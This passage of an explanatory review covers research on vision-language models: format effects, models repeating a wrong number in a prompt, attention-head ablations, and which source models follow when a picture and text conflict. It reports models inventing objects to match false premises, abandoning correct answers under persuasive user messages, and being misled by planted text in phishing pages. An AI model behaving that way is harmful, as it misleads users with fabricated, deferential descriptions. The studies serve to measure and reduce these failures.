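Format can also affect whether a model believes what it reads, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues with passages that contradict a model's stored knowledge. Let F be the share of questions on which the model gave the passage's answer in all three of three attempts. The researchers compare the formats with

G = 100 × (F_picture − F_text) / (F_picture + F_text)

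which is positive if the model follows the picture more often and negative if it follows the text more often.

On passages that another language model had written to support a different answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a G of 42.9, so it followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text ((100 + 42.9) / (100 − 42.9) = 2.5). GPT-5.4 followed the picture about 1.4 times as often as the text. Eight of the ten open models had a G within about four points of zero, which means they followed the picture and the text about equally often.

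Whether models followed pictures or text more often varied by model and by set of passages. On real passages in which the researchers' source had replaced the answer with another name or term, Claude and GPT-5.4 still followed pictures more often, but by smaller ratios of about 1.6 and 1.1. GPT-4o, which had followed pictures more often on the first set, followed text more often on this one. The smaller of two LLaVA models, an older open family, followed text about twice as often as pictures. G only compares the two rates, so a ratio of 2.5 could mean 50% against 20% or 5% against 2%.

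A preference for pictures here is compatible with better scores for text in REST, because REST measures how well a model solves a problem, whereas G measures how readily it gives up a remembered answer, which may have been right. Both show that the format matters, but neither shows which format a model relies on more in general. The pattern changes again when a model receives a picture and a text that support different answers, as a later section describes.

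### Looking for the cause

Some of the difference comes from how images are prepared before the language model receives them. Lee and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL, which followed pictures slightly more often than text, and made it prepare images as LLaVA does, in views of 336 × 336 pixels. Its G fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9, although nothing else had changed. The reverse swap moved LLaVA's G only to −30.9. Image preparation can therefore change which format a model follows, but it isn't the whole explanation. Part of Qwen's shift may also have occurred because it could no longer read some of the passages shown as pictures.

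van Sprang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal representations, the vectors that stand for the input as it passes through the layers. They used 1,000 photographs of objects with one-word or short labels, and gave the open models each label as typed text and as a picture of the written word. For each input they averaged the vectors of its tokens. They then checked how often the vector for a picture was closer in direction to the vector for its own label than to those for the other 999 labels. Models that matched more pictures with their labels also had higher render-equivalence rates in REST.

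This fits the idea that a model answers inconsistently when it represents the same content differently in each format. But the correlation covers only a few models, and stronger models may well be better both at matching pictures with words and at answering questions reliably. The researchers leave open whether more similar representations cause more consistent answers. They suggest training a model to make the representations more similar and checking whether its answers become more consistent.

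In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) tested three small omni models, which accept audio as well as images and text. They used two groups of multiple-choice questions, totaling 1,815, from XModBench, a benchmark that presents matching content in different modalities. The models answered each question once with an audio clip and once with an image. The two answers differed on 23% to 70% of the questions, depending on the model and the group.

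Cho and Park examined the model's internal state at the point where it chooses between the letters A, B, C and D. They first found the part of that state that a simple classifier could use to predict the chosen letter. Three directions are enough for this, because only the differences between the four letters' scores matter. They then trained a second classifier on the rest of the state to predict whether the audio and image answers would differ. It was right 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the three answer directions gave 50% to 65%. Most of the useful signal lay in two directions.

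The researchers tested how these signals affect the answer by shifting the model's internal state along each set of directions. At the largest shift, moving along the answer directions changed between 83% and 100% of the answers. Moving along the two directions that predicted disagreement changed at most 5%, about as many as moving in random directions. So the signal that best predicted disagreement had almost no influence on the model's answers.

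They also created disagreement by taking questions on which the audio and image answers agreed and shifting the answer directions for one format only. Between 77% and 100% of the pairs then disagreed, compared with 5% to 25% when they applied the same shift to both formats. The high rate is not very surprising, because changing one of two matching answers makes them differ by definition. Reaching it also took a shift of 40 times the normal spread of the internal state along those directions. At up to five times the spread, shifting both formats produced more disagreement than shifting one. The experiment shows one way to produce disagreement, but not that ordinary disagreements arise that way.

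The two predictive directions may reflect only how hard or ambiguous a question is, as Cho and Park acknowledge. A model is more likely to give two different answers to a question that is hard for it, whatever the format. In that case, removing the signal would not make the answers agree, because the question would be just as hard. The similarity that van Sprang and colleagues measured could likewise be a symptom rather than a cause. The audio experiment doesn't refute their explanation, because their similarity is a different quantity, compared across models rather than within one. The training experiment they propose would test the explanation directly.

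## How a wrong number in the text changes the count

A vision-language model can count the objects in a picture correctly and then give a different number because the user's request contains a wrong one. This is a form of prompt-induced hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image because the prompt presupposes them. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the cargo example, in which the photograph shows four tiers and the caption gives five. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly counts three waterlilies but describes four when asked to "describe the four waterlilies".

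### The experiment

The researchers tested three open models (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) on CountBench, a collection of 491 captioned pictures for measuring how well models count. Each model has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The results cover pictures of two to nine objects.

For a picture with N objects, the researchers first asked, "How many [objects] are there in the image?" They kept the picture only if the model answered N. They then told the model to "Describe the N + k [objects] in the image", with k from 1 to 5. A program took the first number in the reply, skipping negated ones such as "there are not eight waterlilies", and checked whether it matched the prompt or the picture.

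The first step rules out an ordinary miscount, because the model had already counted correctly from the same picture and changed its answer when the prompt contained another number. The request also changed from a question to an instruction, and the studies of counting showed that a change of wording can alter a count by itself. But wording alone wouldn't make the wrong answers equal N + 1 when the prompt contains N + 1, and N + 5 when it contains N + 5.

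### Few objects and many

With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count. In roughly 20% to 40% of cases, they followed the wrong number in the prompt, mostly when it was off by one. They were more likely to correct larger exaggerations.

With more than four objects, this protection disappeared. The share of replies that matched the prompt approached 80% to 90%, and hardly depended on how much the prompt exaggerated the count. In a further test with prompts that overstated the count by 10, 20 or 50, the models readily described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

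The 80% to 90% can't be typical of LLaVA-OneVision, though. Judging by its accuracy at each count, about 56% of the pictures it counted correctly had five or more objects. Following the prompt on 80% of those and none of the rest would already have given an overall rate of 45%, but the actual rate was 42.6%. Even when there were many objects, LLaVA-OneVision corrected some of the most extreme numbers, whereas the other two models almost always repeated them.

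Some replies contained invented details to go with the false number. Qwen2-VL described 52 wine glasses in a grid of 13 rows and 4 columns, which makes 52, but the picture showed two. Janus-Pro described nine aeroplanes, four in the top row and five in the bottom, but the picture showed four. LLaVA-OneVision described five cars in a two-by-three grid, which is inconsistent because that grid would hold six, and the picture showed four.

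### How far confidence explains it

Rudman and colleagues suggest that models follow the prompt when they are less sure of what they see. When asked how many objects there were, each model gave the true count a high probability for up to four objects. From five on, that probability fell and neighbouring numbers became more likely, even though the researchers had already removed every picture that the model miscounted.

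Accuracy alone doesn't explain the change at four. All three models counted six objects about as accurately as three objects (86% to 89% versus 86% to 91%). Accuracy doesn't show whether a model gave the right answer by a wide or narrow margin.

Across individual pictures, the correlation between a model's initial probability and whether it followed the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. The paper doesn't specify which probability this is. The positive correlations fit the explanation if it is the probability of the number in the prompt, since high confidence in the true count should make a model less likely to follow the prompt. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relation accounts for 21%, 14% and 1% of the variation, so the initial probability predicts almost nothing for LLaVA-OneVision.

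Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similarly modest relation in five other open models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about pictures, with and without a misleading caption. They then used the probability a model assigned to the right answer without the caption to predict whether it would stay right with the caption. The predictions scored between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

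Even the higher correlations don't show that low confidence causes a model to follow the prompt, because pictures with more objects both lower the model's confidence and make it follow the prompt more often. Separating the effect of confidence from the effect of the number of objects requires changing how clear the picture is while keeping its content the same. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) later did this by blurring images, though with other kinds of questions. A section below covers their results.

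### Switching off the heads that copy the number

Rudman and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that moves information from some positions in the input to others, for example from the "5" in the prompt to the position where the model is about to write its own number. To see what a head contributes, researchers can switch it off, which they call ablation.

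The method here was to replace the head's output with its average. If a head produces the vectors H₁, …, H_T at the T positions of the input, the researchers calculated

μ = (1/T) Σ Hₜ

and put μ in place of every Hₜ. The head then contributes the same thing everywhere, so it can no longer pass on anything specific to the "5".

The researchers switched off one head at a time and recorded how often the reply changed from the prompted number to the true one. Switching off the most effective single head corrected the reply in 49% of cases for LLaVA-OneVision, 39% for Qwen2-VL and 31% for Janus-Pro. They then switched off the most effective heads in groups of 3, 5 and 10. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro improved with each increase, reaching 83% and 78%. Qwen2-VL reached 67% with three heads but fell to 3% with ten, probably because the model also needs the larger group for other work. The researchers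 therefore chose three heads for Qwen2-VL and ten for each of the others.

The table gives the results, averaged over k from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers also switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the prompt: all heads on | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Followed the prompt: random heads off | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
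| Followed the prompt: selected heads off | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gave the true count: all heads on | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gave the true count: random heads off | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| Gave the true count: selected heads off | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Turning off random heads made little difference, so the effect doesn't come from damaging the model in general. But the share of replies giving the true count rose by less than the share giving the prompted number fell. With the selected heads off, between 19% and 26% of replies contained neither number, compared with between 5% and 12% before.

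Heads look better than they are when they are measured on the same cases used to select them, and the paper describes no separate set of pictures for the final measurement. But the gap between selected and random heads is too large for this to explain fully, and *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports a similar contrast on 500 held-out cases in five models.

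The researchers also tested the heads chosen for counting on colours. They asked for the colour of an object and then told the model to describe the object in a wrong colour, as in "Describe the purple banana". Before the ablation, LLaVA-OneVision went along with the wrong colour in 99% of cases, Janus-Pro in 85% and Qwen2-VL in 80%. After it, the figures were 5%, 45% and 20%. Some of this improvement comes from replies that mention no colour, which made up 10% to 16% of the total after the ablation. Still, the ablation would not have had this effect if the heads mattered only for numbers.

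The form of the replies also suggests that Janus-Pro was copying the number from the prompt. The prompts always gave the number as a digit. Janus-Pro used a digit in 44% of its replies, and almost all of those were wrong. When it spelled the number out, it was right more often than not. With the selected heads turned off, it used digits in only 3% of replies.

Many of the influential attention heads are in the first layers of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different visual encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and they share their top two heads and five of their top ten. The wrong number's effect on the count therefore probably comes from the language model. It is less clear how the heads produce this effect. In Janus-Pro, the most influential head draws mainly on the image, which is unexpected for a head that is supposed to copy from the prompt.

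The ablation did little harm on other tasks. Accuracy on the plain counting question rose by 4 percentage points for LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one point for the others. On two general tests of vision-language models, no score changed by more than 1.7 points. The models could still copy a sentence when instructed to, though Qwen2-VL fell from 100% to 96%. All of these tests use prompts that agree with the picture. They don't show what happens when the user is right and the model has miscounted. In that case, weakening the prompt's influence could make the answer worse.

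### Obeying or misdescribing

"Describe the five cartons" can be read as an order. Someone given that order with a picture of four might conclude that the speaker had miscounted and describe the cartons without mentioning the error. If the models respond the same way, the experiment measures how politely they follow instructions and gives little evidence of what they take to be in the picture.

Rudman and colleagues accept that a language model given no picture could write about four waterlilies on request without making a mistake. They say this case is different because the prompt contains the words "in the image", which makes the reply a claim about the image, and because the models go on to describe objects that are not there.

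The second reason is convincing where it applies, because politeness doesn't require inventing 13 rows of wine glasses. But the scoring counts any reply whose first number matches the prompt as a hallucination, even if the reply invents nothing else, and the paper doesn't report how many replies invented details. A reply such as "You mention four waterlilies, but I see three" would also count, because "four" comes first and isn't negated. The first reason doesn't cover the colour test, because the prompt printed in the paper for that test lacks the words "in the image".

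Questions are useful evidence here because they don't order the model to describe anything. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) chose objects that would fit a scene but were missing from it. For a baseball game with no cap in view, they asked either whether the image contained a baseball cap or what logo was on the batter's cap. Qwen2-VL, the same model as in the counting experiment, correctly said the object was absent in 86.8% of cases when asked directly, but rejected the question that presupposed the object in only 59.3%. So for at least 27.5% of the pictures, it denied the object when asked directly and accepted it when the question presupposed it.

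So an order isn't necessary, though trust in the user may still play a part, since a question about the logo on a cap also implies that the user has seen a cap. Zhao and colleagues found that misleading captions did less harm when they ended with a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong". Wording also mattered in *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), which tested whether a number supplied with a task shifts a model's output. All four wordings had an effect across three small models, but a number without context had no significant effect on one of them, Gemma-4-E4B.

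Repeating the counting experiment with the added sentence "Correct the number if it is wrong" would directly test whether the models were deferring to the user. Deference would explain most of the result if the models then gave the true count, but not if they still described the extra objects.

### Larger and newer models

Tests on three models with 7 billion parameters can't show how current large models behave, and Rudman and colleagues warn that larger models may not have counterparts to the heads they found. The ablation also requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

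Results for false numbers are also hard to find in other tests. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes them among 13 kinds of false premise but reports results only for broader groups. The scores for the group that covers number and other directly visible properties imply that LLaVA-OneVision recognised only about 23% of the false premises and Qwen2.5-VL 7B about 67%. LLaVA-OneVision was the most resistant of the three models in the counting experiment, so a model that resists one kind of false premise may accept another.

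Zhao and colleagues found that misleading captions reduced accuracy less in closed models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, than in open ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. The closed models often detected the mismatch, but their answers sometimes followed the picture and sometimes the caption. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket", which made the caption fit.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with questions about the position of an absent object that resembles one in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture contains only a newspaper. When asked directly whether the object was there, the models correctly said no in 78% of cases on average, but they rejected the question that presupposed it in only 44%. Rejection rates fell when models reasoned at length before answering, from 75% to 37% for the recent Qwen3.5-Plus and from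 61% to 40% on average for the five models tested both ways. Some of these failures may be charitable readings, since a model could take "magazine" as the user's loose word for the newspaper. That explanation is less plausible when a question says "five" and the picture shows four.

Larger models also accept the more basic false premise that there is a picture. The Decoder reports that *MIRAGE* (2026) asked models 200 questions about images they had not been given. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases.

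None of these studies repeats the counting experiment on a current leading model, but they make it unlikely that making models larger has removed their tendency to accept what a prompt presupposes. Leading models' counts are also unreliable on photographs chosen to mislead a counter, where *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found their accuracy was below 50%.

### Four tiers described as five

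Suppose a user uploads the cargo photograph and writes, "Describe the five tiers of cartons in the image." Here N is 4 and k is 1. What follows is inference, because none of these studies tested tiers of cargo.

The small models mostly kept to the picture for counts up to four, but they were least likely to correct an error of one. A reasonable guess is therefore that they would repeat "five" 20% to 40% of the time, possibly more. The models would be less likely to repeat a packing list that was wrong by ten tiers, because they more often corrected large exaggerations when there were few objects.

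Asking about cartons would probably be worse than asking about tiers. The photograph shows 12 cartons, and five tiers would make 15. Twelve is outside the range of the main experiment, but the models followed the prompt much more often when there were more than four objects. A model that accepted 15 might also describe a stack of three columns and five tiers, which would correctly multiply to 15.

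The experiment is less informative about a user who attaches the packing list and asks, "How many tiers does the photograph show?", because the wrong number is then in a second source and the question doesn't presuppose it. The researchers also didn't test prompts with too low a number. If the list gave three tiers, a model could describe three of the four without inventing anything, so the rates for exaggerated numbers may not apply to numbers that are too low.

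## Which source models follow when picture and text conflict

Even when a user's question presupposes nothing, the model may have to deal with two sources that disagree, such as a photograph and an attached packing list. To find out which source a model follows, researchers ask it each question with the image alone, with the text alone, and with both. They keep only the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differ, because when those answers match, the third can't show which source the model followed.

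Suppose a model answers "four" from the cargo photograph and "five" from the list. If it answers "five" when it has both, it followed the text. If it answers "four", it followed the image, and if it answers "six", it followed neither. The text preference ratio is

TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

where p_text and p_image are the shares of these conflicts in which the model followed each source. Say the single-source answers differ on 80 of 100 questions. With both sources, the model gives the text's answer to 45 of the 80, the image's answer to 15, and some other answer to 20. The ratio is 45 / (45 + 15) = 75%. The other 20 drop out of the calculation, so the model actually followed the text in only 56% of the conflicts (45/80).

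The ratio compares the model's answer with the ones it gave from the image alone and the text alone, so it doesn't depend on which of those is correct. If a model miscounts the tiers in the image as three and still answers "three" when the list is attached, it has followed the image.

### The first large measurement

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) defined this ratio and measured it for ten models on 5,500 questions. The questions covered everyday photographs (VQAv2), documents (DocVQA), mathematical problems with figures (MathVista), and recognising the brand behind a website. They paired each question with three kinds of text in turn. Matching text supported the right answer, corrupted text supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text was a passage from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted descriptions. For a question about the green vegetable on a pizza,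 one description mentions pepper slices and the other broccoli florets.

The table shows what corrupted text did to seven of the models.

| Model | VQAv2 accuracy, image only | VQAv2 accuracy, with corrupted text | Ratio, VQAv2 | Ratio, DocVQA | Ratio, MathVista | Ratio, brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
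| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 80.3% | 7.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 57.2% | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered more accurately than Claude Sonnet from photographs alone, but it lost almost two thirds of its accuracy when false descriptions were added. Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose slightly, though this may be chance. A high score on pictures alone therefore doesn't show how a model will behave when a picture has a caption.

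The ratio also varies by task within the same model. GPT-4o mini's was 80% on the mathematical problems but 7% on the brands, and Qwen2-VL-7B's was 70% and 3%.

In the brand test, each model received a webpage's HTML code and a screenshot. Phishing pages imitate well-known companies, and an attacker can plant another company's name in the code to mislead an automatic detector. Planted names cut Molmo's accuracy from 87.4% to 41.4% but didn't reduce GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet's. Most models had their lowest ratios on this task. One reason may be that a planted name is only one item in long code, whereas GPT-4o's descriptions were meant to answer the question.

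Deng and colleagues call their main finding "blind faith in text". The phrase describes LLaVA-NeXT much better than Claude Sonnet. All ten models in the study date from 2024.

### Instructions, size and relevance

Telling a model which source to use had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image. When the text was corrupted, telling the models to focus on the image raised accuracy on VQAv2 by 4 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 5.6 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

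*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) reports a somewhat larger benefit from an instruction to look at the image first. Thirteen models did tasks in which a description made a false claim about the picture, and the instruction reduced their errors from 32.5% to 25.5%. In a separate check, the models rejected the false claim 85% of the time. In cases where they had rejected it, the instruction reduced errors on the tasks from 27.6% to 19.7%. In cases where they had accepted it, errors stayed at about 59%. The instruction thus helped models use what they could already see, without improving how well they saw.

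Larger models relied on text a little less. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio for corrupted text on VQAv2 fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. On documents, the ratio fell only from 87.8% to 82.7%.

Models mostly ignored clearly irrelevant text. Deng and colleagues also used a search program to find passages that resembled the question but had nothing to do with the picture. A packing list for a different load of cartons would be one example. The better the passage matched the question, the more often models followed it. For Molmo, the ratio exceeded 10% with the best match.

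The researchers suggest that models favour text because their training contains far more of it. They support this with a theorem about a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples that combine text and images. The upper limit on its expected error with combined data includes the term

N / (N + M) × ε

where ε measures how much the model's error can differ between the two kinds of data. For text-only data, the corresponding term is M / (N + M) × ε. If 90% of the examples are text only, the terms are 0.9ε and 0.1ε. But these are limits on the error. A higher limit doesn't mean that the error is higher, and even a higher error on combined data wouldn't show that the model errs towards the text. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

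### The order of the sources

The order of the image and text also matters, though two studies at first seem to disagree about how. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, relied more on the text when the text came first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, found that models relied more on the image when the text came first.

The later study kept the instructions at the beginning and the question at the end, and swapped only the image and the description. The instructions told the model to answer from the image. With contradictory descriptions, three small open models chose the image's answer this often:

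| Model and source of the pictures | Image first | Image last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Idefics3-8B, GQA | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Pixtral-12B, GQA | 23.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQAv2 | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Idefics3-8B, VQAv2 | 66.9% | 95.0% |
| Pixtral-12B, VQAv2 | 61.7% | 75.8% |

The same models were right 90% to 99% of the time when given only the image. Reversing the order of the image and an unrelated text changed the results by less than 3 points, so order matters mainly when the sources conflict. Speech recordings also had more influence when they came after a contradictory text.

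The two studies differ in what moved along with the text. In the prompt of *Words or Vision*, the description shared a block with the task instructions and a warning that the text might be wrong, so moving the text also moved the instructions and the warning. With that prompt, Li and colleagues reproduced the earlier result in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose accuracy fell from 42.6% to 28.9% when the image came last.

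The next test used 807 questions that the model could answer from either source alone. In this model at least, putting the image last reduced answers that followed the image by 28.6 points when the instructions and the warning moved with the text, but increased them by 9.5 points when the instructions and the warning stayed at the beginning.

A test without images doesn't support the idea that models simply favour whatever they read last. The models read a correct and a false description in both orders, and the advantage of coming last ranged from −11 to +56 points. When the prompt told the model to prioritise the image in any conflict, 89% to 145% of the original order effect remained.

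### Preferences that change with the question

A model can also favour the text on easy questions and the picture on hard ones. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on problems presented both as text and as a picture. In one task, the model had to decide whether two points in a network are connected, using a drawing and a table of the connections. In another, it had to find the roots of a polynomial (the values at which it equals zero) from a formula and a graph. The researchers altered the text so that it led to a different answer from the picture, and counted only problems that the model solved when the two agreed.

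Bias here is the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text. If every answer follows one source or the other, a bias of −60 means that 20% follow the image and 80% follow the text. Across models and tasks, the published values range from −85.1 to +56.8.

The models tended to follow the table for small networks, but most followed only the drawing for networks with 32 or more connections. For polynomials, they strongly favoured the formula at degree 1 and increasingly followed the graph from degree 2 on.

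The models may have turned to the picture on harder equations because the text had become the harder source. A cubic equation is much harder to solve than a linear one, but the graphs marked the roots in red, so reading them off the picture was hardly more difficult. On the science questions, where a hard problem could be hard in both forms, the shift toward the picture was less clear and many answers were simply wrong.

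The preprint has figures for GPT-4o that allow a rough check of this idea. (Its lowest bias value for any model was −74.4, so some values changed before publication.)

| Task | Right from text alone | Right from image alone | Bias when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected points | 92.9% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
| Shape of a function | 94.1% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| Roots of a polynomial | 34.7% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
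| Science questions | 92.9% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Positions of objects | 98.8% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

A model's accuracy with each source alone doesn't predict which one it will follow. GPT-4o favoured the source it could use on the polynomials. On the first two tasks, however, it did about equally well with either source, yet strongly favoured one source on the first and the other on the second. It leaned slightly towards the image when asked about the positions of objects, though it was far more accurate with text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked the models which source would be easier to use. The stronger models tended to name the source they had followed, whereas weaker models often judged from the general description of the task and ignored the problem itself.

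### Text that argues

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 models respond to text written to persuade them of a wrong answer. Their dataset, ConText-VQA, has 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs, and every model had answered all of them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages supporting a wrong option by repeating the false claim, arguing from supposed details in the picture, claiming expertise or appealing to emotion. For a photograph in which the highest bird was flying, for example, one message insisted that the answer had to be "sitting", however one looked at it.

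After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 16.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was clearly following the messages. Accuracy was 27.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.9% for GPT-4o and 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the messages, which may have made them less likely to sway it.

Results differed widely between styles, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o kept between 80% and 87% of its answers against logic, claimed expertise and emotion, but only 26% against plain repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest answers against logic (10.5%) and the most against repetition (59.3%).

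Larger models within the same family again resisted persuasion better, but general ability poorly predicted resistance. Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered 86.7% of the original pool of questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o. After up to four rounds of persuasion, it kept 18.3% of its correct answers, while GPT-4o kept 66.5%.

The user sends the messages after the model has answered. A model that then changes its answer may be deferring to an insistent user, which is different from relying on a document over a photograph. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning.

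### Models that choose the picture

In some other results, models favoured the image. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten omni models an image, a sentence and a sound, each about something different, and asked which of three labels best described the example's main subject. Eight of the ten models chose the image's label more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text's label in 7%. When given only an image and a sentence, all ten models favoured the image.

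Yan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary vision-language models, which tend to follow the text. But the difference between the tests may matter more than the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the eight models that mostly chose the image, yet in ConText-VQA it was among the models most often misled by false text.

The sources in the omni test don't really contradict each other, since a picture of a car and the sentence "the bird is squawking" can both be accurate. The model has to pick one as the subject of the example, and the photograph is a reasonable choice. In ConText-VQA, however, the text makes a claim about the photograph, which the model has to accept or reject.

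LLaVA-OneVision also favours different sources in different tests. When Hua and colleagues asked it to report what one source contained, it leaned towards the image. A conflicting image hurt its reports of captions far more than a conflicting caption hurt its reports of images. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a model of the same family a picture, a contradictory text and a question. It gave the text's answer 54.6% of the time and the picture's 33.5%. Two of the other three models in that test also favoured the text. The third, Qwen3, slightly favoured the picture (47.3% against 42.2%), but switched to favouring the text when the picture was blurred. The next section describes a model that explains such shifts by the strength of the evidence from each source.

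### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Which source a model follows depends a lot on which model wrote the false text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 images of strange scenes, each paired with a false sentence that made the scene sound normal. GPT-5.1 scored only 7.9% when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences, but 68.0% on a subset of 100 images when GPT-4o wrote them. The selection of images can't explain the whole gap. A score of 7.9% on 499 images is about 39 correct answers, so even if all of them had been among those 100 images, GPT-5.1 would have scored 39% there with the original sentences.

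False sentences written for a test often state the wrong answer outright, as GPT-4o was instructed to do in *Words or Vision*. Such sentences are more like a packing list that reads "five high" than a long report in which the wrong figure appears once. Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking two contradictory passages, giving the model one as text and the other as a picture of text, and then swapping the formats. If one passage is more convincing, each format benefits from it once.

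The studies also differ in whether and how their prompts warned models about the text. The prompts in *Words or Vision* cautioned the model about the text, and LLaVA-NeXT's ratio was still 85.5%. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% even though its prompt told it to prioritize the image. The main results in ConText-VQA come from prompts without such a reminder, and adding one raised the average accuracy of the four closed models by 4 to 9 points.

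Scoring can also distort the ratio. Deng and colleagues count an answer based on both sources as following the image only if it exactly matches the image-only answer. If a model answers "pepper" from the image alone and "green pepper" with both sources, the second answer counts as following neither. The ratio alone is also a poor measure of how much harm the text did. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B had almost the same ratio on VQAv2 (27% and 29%), but corrupted text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 points and Qwen2-VL's by 35. Following the text can account for at most 29 of those 35 points, so at least 5 must come from answers that matched neither source.

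The studies also differ on what the model should have done. *Words or Vision* and ConText-VQA treat the image as correct. *Beyond Text-Dominance* treats neither source as correct and records which one the model follows. Pezeshkpour and colleagues regard following either source as bias, because the ideal model would point out the conflict. In *Words or Vision*, a reply that pointed out the conflict would match neither source, so it would lower accuracy and be left out of the ratio. The multiple-choice tests have no option for pointing out the conflict.

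### The newest models

*SIGNPOST-Bench* tests newer models than most of these studies do, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But its misleading text is inside the photograph, and a model may treat a sign in a picture differently from a document the user attached. No known study tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 on conflicts between picture and text.

The closest substitute is *ChemArgus* (2026), which gave models chemistry problems with either the original figures or written descriptions of them, so the two never conflicted. On whole problems, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 7 points lower with the figures than with the descriptions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2 points higher. On single steps, Claude Opus 5 scored 3 points higher with the figures. These modest gaps don't show what the models would do if a figure and its description disagreed. The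 four open models that Pan and colleagues tested were also about equally accurate with either source alone, at 82% to 88%, yet three of them followed the text in most conflicts.

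## How the strength of each source decides the answer

When a photograph shows four tiers but the packing list gives five, a model may answer "five" because the list is stronger evidence: it states the number outright, while the model has to work out the number in the photograph from pixels. Or the model may give text extra weight regardless of its quality. The text preference ratio can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it only measures how often the model follows the text.

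Barua and colleagues separate the two with a rule borrowed from research on human perception. Psychologists at first thought that one sense dominates when the senses conflict, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy. In later experiments, they made the visual information less clear and found that the dominant sense could change. People seem to weight each sense by how reliable it is at the moment, with some added bias.

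### Deriving the rule

Take the question "How many tiers are there?" and compare only two answers, the list's "five" and the photograph's "four". Let t be the text and v the image. The model's preference when it has both is the log-odds

s = log [ P(five | t, v) / P(four | t, v) ]

A positive value favours "five", and 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts it to the chance of "five" when "four" is the only alternative.

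By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given some evidence is proportional to two things multiplied together: how probable the answer was beforehand, and how probable the evidence would be if the answer were true. Dividing the expression for "five" by the one for "four" and taking logarithms gives

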